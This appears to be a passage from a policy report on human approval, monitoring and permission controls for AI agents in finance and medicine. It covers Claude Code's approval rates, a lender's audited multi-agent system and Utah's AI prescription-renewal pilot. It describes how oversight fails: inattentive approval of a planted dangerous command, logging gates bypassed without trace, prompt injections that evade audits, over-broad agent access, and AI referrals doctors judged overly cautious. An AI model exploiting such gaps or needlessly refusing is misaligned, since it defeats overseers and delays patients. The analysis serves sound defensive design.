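| Jabbour and colleagues | 259 | 62% of treatment decisions correct (no AI) | 50% correct |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 | Score of 84.9% (correct advice) | Score of 73.3% (errors in half the cases) |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 | 38.8% gave the AI's wrong diagnosis (advice hidden) | 55.8% gave it |

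Expertise reduces people's tendency to accept wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were always correct to build trust, and users usually come to trust real products in the same way. Scepticism may not help much. In the first experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a wrong AI classification influenced most of the physicians regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was.

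Training reviewers to distrust AI could lead them to reject correct output. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. A firm therefore has to measure both how often reviewers refuse wrong drafts and how often they accept right ones.

### What a 97% acceptance rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask programmers for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

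Like the loan officers who rarely disagree with an accurate assistant, a reviewer who accepts nearly every request isn't necessarily careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and accepts the rest, for an acceptance rate of 99%. A reviewer who accepts everything without reading it has a rate only one percentage point higher, but catches none of the dangerous requests.

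People can also have good reason to accept advice that contradicts their first opinion. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI's answer. When its answer differed from theirs, they switched to it 79.2% of the time, and 95.9% of those switches led to a correct diagnosis. Across all 1,300 assessments, the clinicians corrected 384 errors and introduced 46 new ones after seeing the AI's answer.

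Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires giving them requests they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

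This result is strong evidence of inattention, though the rate could differ in a bank or hospital. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code or money at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaces most of these requests with an automated check. The decline over a session is still a serious warning for any firm that expects an employee to approve hundreds of drafts a day.

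Users seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch, because some users may prefer another approach.

### Pressure to approve

A reviewer who spots a wrong action may still let it through if refusing has serious drawbacks. There is less direct evidence on this condition than on the other three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

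A heavy workload gives reviewers an unintended reason to accept drafts. Accepting usually takes one click, while refusing may mean writing an explanation, calling a customer and redoing the work. In a 2017 study of primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit.

Employers can set targets that penalize employees for disagreeing with software. In November 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told employees to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that employees who strayed from this target risked discipline. UnitedHealth said it didn't use the algorithm to make coverage decisions. If STAT's account is right, the employees knew enough to disagree with the software but could rarely do so without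 risking discipline.

Earlier that year, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor cannot review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so approval at that speed does not check the software's decision.

Fear of blame can also push reviewers to agree with the software. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, 2,000 American adults judged doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. A reviewer who expects this reaction can reduce the risk of blame by agreeing with the software, at least when its advice is conventional.

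Accountability can also improve review. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students on a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for accuracy or overall performance. The effect probably depends on what the firm measures. A bonus based on files closed per hour gives a loan officer a reason to accept the assistant's label, while a manager who checks a sample of decisions for accuracy gives the officer a reason to open the file.

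### Minutes per case

Approval may still be useful despite these failures. Most of the studies tested people with a particular screen and workload, and a firm can change both. The simplest thing to change first is how much time reviewers have.

Suppose a bank employee has six hours a day to review drafts from an AI feature, and a proper check takes four minutes.

| | 60 drafts a day | 600 drafts a day |
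|---|---|---|
| Time available per draft | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Drafts the employee can check properly | All 60 | 90 |
| Employees needed to check every draft | 1 | 7 |

An employee who receives 600 drafts a day can either rush every check or read 90 carefully and leave 510 unread. If 1% of the drafts are wrong, there are six wrong drafts a day, and a random 90 will include about one of them. The bank can hire six more people, reduce the number of drafts, or accept that most of its approvals involve no real check. The AI Act requires competent overseers but doesn't specify how much time they need.

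### Asking less often

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic medical centre where new software produced an average of 48 alerts per patient admission. A later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria. The redesign cut alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted the remaining ones more readily.

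A firm that stops asking for approval of harmless actions saves time, and wrong actions become a larger share of the requests that remain. This should help reviewers catch them, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for tools in pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

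A firm can safely drop approval requests for actions that change nothing important, such as reading a public share price. It has less freedom with regulated actions, because the law may require a person to decide on each one. It also has to be careful about what replaces the person. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But that check relies on a second model's judgment and isn't an execution block, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

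### Showing the reason and what looks different

A reviewer may judge a draft better if it comes with reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with different kinds of help from GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

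It is less clear that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. When the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, they followed the diagnosis in about 30% of cases, with or without the step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% compared with 75%), which may explain part of the gain. Ranked lists of five possible diagnoses misled radiologists most. They followed the top diagnosis 80% of the time when both it and its explanation were wrong.

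Other research is mixed on whether explanations help people catch AI errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

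The brokerage's assistant should therefore give reasons that a customer can verify, such as "One company makes up 98% of your account," which the customer can easily compare with the list of holdings. "This sale improves your long-term outlook" sounds reassuring, but the customer can't check it.

The screen can also direct attention to what is unusual about a draft. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a related idea with 72 doctors, who saw ChatGPT recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

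A brokerage could flag unusual orders without another AI model by comparing each draft order with the customer's own history and showing a message such as "This order is 40 times larger than your usual trade". The London trader found the $444 billion mistake in a similar way, when a number on the risk screen differed from what the trader expected. There is no direct trial of this kind of message for share orders. It would need to appear rarely, because customers will soon stop noticing a warning that appears on every third order.

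### Typing the amount instead of clicking "OK"

A reviewer can click "OK" without reading anything. Typing a key value takes a little longer and requires some thought about the action.

In a randomised trial published in 2013, Jason Adelman and colleagues tested whether confirming a patient's identity reduces a common mistake, entering an order in the wrong patient's record. The trial included more than 4,000 hospital clinicians. Some saw the patient's identity and confirmed it with a click, while others had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could order anything. Compared with no check, the click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and typing reduced them by 40%. The researchers counted an order as probably wrong if a clinician cancelled it within minutes and soon placed it for another patient, so they missed mistakes that nobody noticed.

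The reviewer should type what they intend, without copying it from the screen. If the Citibank manager had had to enter the amount that should leave the bank, the manager would have typed about $7.8 million, and the software could have refused to send $894 million. The London trader would have typed $58 million, which doesn't match $196 billion. In both cases, ordinary software would have caught the error even if the person never looked at the total.

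Other kinds of effort help less. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) studied a Japanese hospital where doctors used passwords to override drug alerts. A password makes the doctor pause and records who made the decision, but the doctor types the same password whether the prescription is safe or dangerous.

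For judgments with no single key value, a firm can ask the reviewer to decide before seeing the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. A loan officer could read the file, record "accept" or "decline", and only then see the assistant's label. This takes about as long as working without the assistant, so a bank would probably use it only for a sample of files or the most serious decisions.

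Withholding the AI's advice only when it is likely to be wrong can still lead to missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with a second group of clinicians, who saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of a wrong prediction. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working without AI did. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong with the patient.

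### Planting errors to test attention

Airport security software sometimes inserts a fake image of a weapon into a real X-ray of a bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. This keeps screeners alert and shows the airport how often they miss something. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback made people miss fewer rare targets afterwards.

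A bank can do the same with an approval queue. The software occasionally adds a draft with a known fault, such as a loan refusal that cites the wrong income. It has to mark the draft in a way the reviewer can't see, so that the refusal never reaches an applicant, even if approved. If the reviewer misses the fault, the software immediately displays an explanation.

The bank needs a fair number of planted errors to draw conclusions. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If a team catches 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53–67%. The bank should also count how many correct drafts each reviewer refuses, because someone who refuses everything would catch every planted error.

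Planted errors suit employees better than customers, who would be alarmed to find a false order in their account. They also take time to check, so a bank that adds 30 to a queue of 600 drafts needs another two hours a day. And they test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. A pharmacist may catch every wrong dose that the clinic plants and still approve lisinopril for a pregnant woman whose record doesn't mention the pregnancy.

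## How far the three controls make up for one another's failures

A firm that combines permissions, monitoring and an approval step expects each control to catch some of the wrong actions that the others miss. Suppose the permissions let through 10% of wrong actions, the monitor misses 20% and the reviewer misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated and the monitor raises its alert in time for someone to stop the action, only 0.6% of wrong actions get past all three (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3).

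The result is much worse if a single cause can defeat all three controls together. Suppose this happens in 5% of cases, and the controls fail independently in the other 95%. About 5.6% of wrong actions then get through (5% + 95% × 0.6%), more than nine times as many. Improving one control barely helps, while removing half of the shared cause helps a lot:

| Change | Wrong actions that get through |
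|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| Halve the monitor's own miss rate, from 20% to 10% | 5.3% |
| Add a fourth control that misses 20% and has the same weakness | 5.1% |
| Halve the shared cause, from 5% to 2.5% | 3.1% |

These rates are invented, and no published test appears to have run all three controls on the same errors in regulated software. A firm that tests each control separately can badly underestimate the risk. In this example, the shared cause raises each control's failure rate, so the firm would find that the permissions let through 14.5% of wrong actions, the monitor misses 24% and the reviewer misses 33.5%. Multiplying these gives 1.2%, about a fifth of the true combined rate. To measure the true rate, the firm has to send the same planted errors through all three controls and count how many get past all of them.

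Controls can also affect one another without any shared cause. If permissions and monitoring remove most wrong actions before a person sees them, the reviewer encounters wrong actions less often, and people miss a larger share of the things they rarely see. The reviewer's 30% miss rate could therefore rise as the other controls improve.

### Causes that defeat all three controls

A single wrong record can cause the permission rule, the monitor and the reviewer all to fail. Suppose a faulty data feed gives a share's price as $0.40 instead of $40, and the brokerage's assistant drafts an order to sell 1,000 shares. At the wrong price the order is worth $400, so it passes the $500 limit. The monitor uses the same price, so it doesn't flag the trade. The approval screen shows "$400", and the customer approves a sale of shares worth $40,000. A second price source in any one of the three controls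 could have exposed the error.

A single misconfigured account can also remove all three controls. Suppose an administrator gives the assistant the service account of an overnight job that rebalances portfolios. That account may submit orders, the monitor ignores it because it makes thousands of trades a night, and the order system treats its orders as already approved.

An overlooked route, such as an old tool for uploading orders in bulk, is equally damaging, because orders that take it may never reach the enforcement point, the log that the monitor reads or the approval screen. All three controls, not only permissions, therefore depend on complete mediation.

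### Identity checks for a consumer credit product

There is little evidence on how the controls work together in a real regulated business. Surapani and colleagues found that few documented deployments reliably let a firm trace an agent's actions to a person, keep them within what that person delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards. The most detailed account is by Guda and colleagues, who report on a system they built themselves, the identity-checking system with the outdated policy described earlier. Outsiders can't check the results because the firm's operational and audit records are confidential.

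American lenders must verify their customers' identities. Before it adopted agents, this lender handled about 100 cases a day with a mixture of automated rules and staff, and took a median of two to three days for each. In the new system, one agent coordinates four others, which verify identity documents, fetch credit bureau data, check which bank-transfer policy applies and decide whether the applicant needs extra verification. The coordinating agent then recommends that the lender pass, reject or refer the case. People handle the referred cases, and the software settles the straightforward ones automatically.

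Guda and colleagues derived five properties that every case should have:

1. Every step carries the same case number.
2. Each agent uses only the tools that its role and task allow.
3. Every decision that depends on a policy uses the version currently approved and in force.
4. No raw document or personally identifying information reaches the AI model.
5. An auditor can rebuild the whole basis of the decision from the case number alone, in a form that the lender could disclose to the applicant.

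For the fourth property, ordinary software extracts the fields the check needs and removes personal details or replaces them with codes. This also gives an attacker less room to hide instructions, although a malicious value in an extracted field could still reach the model. But the model can't use anything outside those fields, so unusual cases go to staff.

### Rebuilding a decision from its case number

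To link the logs, the team required a case number on every call and recorded it with every result. An auditor can now start from a rejected application and find each check the agents made and each policy they consulted.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* also sets out a reference design in which the software numbers the log entries within each case. A simple case might look like this:

| Entry | Event | What the log records |
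|---|---|---|
| 1 | Redaction | Evidence that the software removed personal details |
| 2 | Policy lookup | The document, its version and the time |
| 3 | Model call | A link to the redaction evidence |
| 4 | Tool call starts | The agent, the tool, the permission and a hash of the inputs |
| 5 | Tool call ends | Hashes of the inputs and the result |
| 6 | Decision | The outcome and the factors behind it |

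Before a decision takes effect, the software checks the audit record. If entry 3 is missing, the software finds a gap in the numbering. If entry 4 has no matching entry 5, something failed during the tool call. If the record is incomplete, the software sends the case to a person, so the record also works as an execution block for cases that the firm couldn't explain later.

A hash can confirm that a stored document is unchanged, but nobody can recover the document from the hash. The lender must therefore also keep the documents and results for as long as an applicant might challenge the decision.

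### What the theorem proves

Guda and colleagues prove that, in their design, the check reports a complete record if and only if the case has all five properties. The proof holds only under certain conditions:

- Every tool call passes through the gate that checks and logs it, and every model call passes through the redaction step.
- The log contains every fact that the check tests, and nobody can alter it.
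- The rules and labels that the check relies on are correct.

The paper describes bypassing the gate as the main practical danger. If a developer's script contacts the credit bureau directly, for example, the call never reaches the log. The software numbers entries only when it writes them to the log, so the missing call leaves no gap in the numbering. The record looks complete even though the agent may have broken a rule.

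Wrong rules are just as hard to detect. If an administrator gives an agent too broad a role, the check confirms that the role allowed each call. The theorem also doesn't cover permitted misuse or prove that a perfectly recorded decision was right.

An auditor can detect some prompt injections by comparing the reasons for a decision with those the policy would have produced. If hidden text makes an agent reject someone for a reason the policy doesn't recognise, the two won't match. But if the text changes a recorded date of birth and the agent applies the policy correctly to the false date, the reasons will match and the auditor will miss the injection.

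The published software that implements the design runs on synthetic data and is separate from the lender's system. The theorem is therefore a guide to building such a system, but it does not show that the lender's system met the theorem's conditions.

### What worked and what failed

About four in five cases went through automatically on the same day. Staff finished the rest within a week. Some of these applicants may have waited longer than under the old process, which took a median of two to three days. The new records passed the lender's internal reviews of how it documents refusals. The paper gives no rate of wrong decisions, so its results show faster processing and better records but not greater accuracy.

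The agents initially ran under service accounts with far more access than any one task needed, because the lender's access system couldn't tie a credential to a single agent's job. Access reviews found permissions that nobody could justify. No agent had misused them, but the lender couldn't show an auditor that its agents were unable to exceed their role.

The outdated policy did affect customers. The compliance team had dropped extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept following the old version because a person had not yet approved the new document for their use. The paper is inconsistent about this approval step. One passage gives it as the cause of the delay, and another describes it as part of the remedy that followed. Either way, an approval step meant to block bad policy documents can also delay sound policy changes.

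As explained earlier, permissions and monitoring were poorly suited to catching this error, and most cases never reached a person. Even the completeness check would have passed them, because the system still listed the old policy as approved. Internal audit, which found the error, checked the agents' work against the lender's current policy instead of the copy the agents used. Guda and colleagues now suggest sending affected cases to staff whenever a newer policy is awaiting approval.

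Linking the logs also took a lot of work. The existing tools had no place for a case number, so the team had to change, retest and revalidate every tool. A firm that plans for audit records before it builds its tools can avoid most of this work.

About one in nine applicants couldn't use the system because it required both a working phone number and a working email address for security, and they had only one of the two. The lender considered a separate process for them but decided it would be too expensive for the product. These applicants are not included in the one in five cases that went to staff. Out of 900 applicants, roughly 100 never entered the system, 640 got a same-day result and 160 waited for a person.

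The lender's legal obligations to those 100 people are unclear. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B removed the test under which a neutral requirement could count as discrimination because of its effects, though state laws may still apply. Permissions, monitoring and approval don't address this failure, because all three govern what the software does with a case after accepting it.

### Approve every action, or automate within limits

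This lender let software decide routine cases and sent the rest to people. The main dispute about execution blocks is whether a firm should handle regulated actions this way where the law allows it.

Supporters of having a person approve every action point out that a reviewer can learn facts that aren't in any record, for example by asking a patient whether she is pregnant. Software may repeat the same mistake with every customer, while different doctors tend to make different mistakes. Approval also makes a named person answerable for each action. On this view, the poor results of rushed reviewers are a reason to give reviewers more time and better screens, not to remove them.

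Supporters of limited automation reply that the realistic alternative to software is often a busy person clicking "approve", or a long wait, which can also cause harm, as when a patient runs out of medicine. If the software handles only narrow, familiar tasks and refers anything unusual, people can spend their time on the cases that need judgment. Permissions can also limit the damage the software does when it is wrong.

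The two sides largely disagree about the quantities in a simple comparison. Approval is worthwhile if:

```
share of actions that are wrong × share of those the reviewer catches × harm from each
        > cost of review and delay per action
```

Suppose one action in 200 is wrong, each wrong action does $2,000 of harm, and review and delay cost $3 per action. Review is worthwhile if the reviewer catches half of the wrong actions, which prevents $5 of harm per action on average, but not if the reviewer catches only a fifth, which prevents $2. If a mistake could kill someone, even a mediocre reviewer may be worth the expense. The comparison should count only errors that the software's other controls would have let through.

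### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is meant to test limited automation. The company Doctronic runs the AI under an agreement that temporarily waives certain state rules. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, before the January launch.

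A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a current medicine. The software compares the label with records from Surescripts, a network that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The AI then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent medical events. If renewing the prescription seems appropriate, the AI prepares the renewal for the pharmacy. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, the AI refers the patient to a doctor.

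Permissions do much of the work. The original list has 192 medicines, and the AI can renew them only for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The software also logs every decision point, and another AI model reviews every conversation. Doctors' involvement shrinks as the pilot proceeds:

| Patients | What Doctronic's doctors review |
|---|---|
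| First 250 | Every renewal decision, before anything goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Only the review of the first 250 patients is an execution block. Under the monthly sampling, a wrong renewal has at least a 90% chance of not being reviewed, and even if a doctor finds it, the patient may already have taken the medicine. The agreement lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no score that the AI must reach before doctors reduce their review.

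The state also agreed not to discipline a doctor for relying on the AI when the doctor's name appears on a renewal, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. A doctor's name on one of these prescriptions therefore doesn't mean the doctor assessed it. The agreement doesn't waive patients' right to sue.

The list includes lisinopril, the drug from the earlier pregnancy example. If a patient doesn't mention that she's pregnant, the dispensing record won't show it either. The AI, the model that reviews its conversations and a doctor who reads only what the AI collected would then all rely on the same incomplete information.

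### The dispute with Utah's doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the pilot after it had started, and in an April letter asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without this review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

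The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), issued the next day, refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal. It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. This was a good answer about the pilot as it stood in April but a weaker one about the later stages, because it relied mainly on the approval step that those stages remove.

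Critics wanted the AI to have access to patients' full health records, which can show recent test results, a new diagnosis or a pregnancy. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office that runs the pilot agreed that these records allow better decisions but argued that ordinary renewals often happen without them. Clinicians commonly approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. In Utah, a pharmacist may provide an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or of the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval.

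The memorandum also acknowledges the main weakness of this comparison, which is that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, but the AI can do neither. The pilot covers long-term illness, where changes since the last appointment matter most. The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, but letting them decline both.

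Its other main argument was about missed medicine, which some estimates link to 125,000 American deaths and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending a year. Only part of this harm comes from difficulty getting renewals. Patients also skip medicines because of price or side effects, so these figures don't measure how much the pilot could save.

The office did respond to specific criticism of the drug list. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding safeguards for several others. Before renewing certain blood thinners, for example, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent surgery and other medicines, and the case would go to a doctor if any answer was worrying. These patients would also need current laboratory results. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the same memorandum's statement that the list already excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring.

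It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company claimed it couldn't be liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

Outside opinion on the pilot was divided. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in JAMA Health Forum, called it "a measured step" with meaningful safeguards. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Bressman wants the AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, though he doesn't oppose AI prescribing. The state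 and the licensing board have since set up a joint working group.

### Results so far

The state published results from the first five months in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal 97% of the time.

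For every 1,000 cases, the AI therefore recommended about 720 renewals. The first doctor questioned about 65, and neither doctor accepted about 22 of those. Without prior review, all 720 would have gone to pharmacies. The doctors had asked for more information about the 22 but had not found that the medicine would cause harm, so these renewals were not necessarily dangerous.

The 97% figure probably overstates how well the AI performed. A second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The doctors worked for Doctronic and may have been influenced by the AI's recommendation. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a pregnancy that it had failed to uncover. The state has begun an independent review.

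The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of its clinical referrals and called the rest overly cautious. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. This would save doctors' time, but the AI could then approve some cases that it now correctly refers.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It rated the risk when doctors and the AI disagreed as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to manipulate the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office didn't yet have strong evidence that the pilot helped patients.

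Later figures show that the test has been small. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article on a site about AI in medicine, cites data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. From January to September the system received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic says there were no adverse events. Even with none in 600 renewals, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as one in 200. For at least the first seven months, doctors also approved renewals before they went out, so the record is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be without them.

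The pilot was still at this stage in August, although Perrone had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Nonalgorithmic says the first 250 reviews apply to each group of medicines, while the agreement refers to 250 patients in total. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement, doctors would have to review 2,250 requests in advance before all nine could move on. Utah's published results therefore concern an AI that prepares renewals under an execution block, and don't yet test the policy of letting it act alone.

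Utah has nevertheless expanded its programme. In October, Vaidya reported on three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). The partners include University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

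### Utah's draft definition of a real review

On 24 November, Utah's AI office and a state legislator published a draft law for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises its definition of meaningful review. A licensed clinician must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Five arrangements don't count:

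- spot checks that leave most outputs unread
- a review that takes place once the patient already has the result
- a purely technical check, such as whether the software finished or someone filled in every field
- automatic release unless a clinician objects
- a review by a clinician whose workload, time or information doesn't allow a proper judgment of each case

By this definition, only the first stage of the Doctronic pilot could involve meaningful review. In the next stage, renewals are checked afterwards, and in the last, a sample is checked. The draft would let a company use such a system in Utah only under a temporary agreement with the state, with regular audits.

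It would also make anyone who controls an autonomous system liable for malpractice, as a health care provider is, when the system harms a patient. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system. The patient could recover full damages from any one of them. A hospital that configures the system might be among them, which would give it a financial reason to check the drug list, the monitoring and the rules for referring patients before switching the system on.
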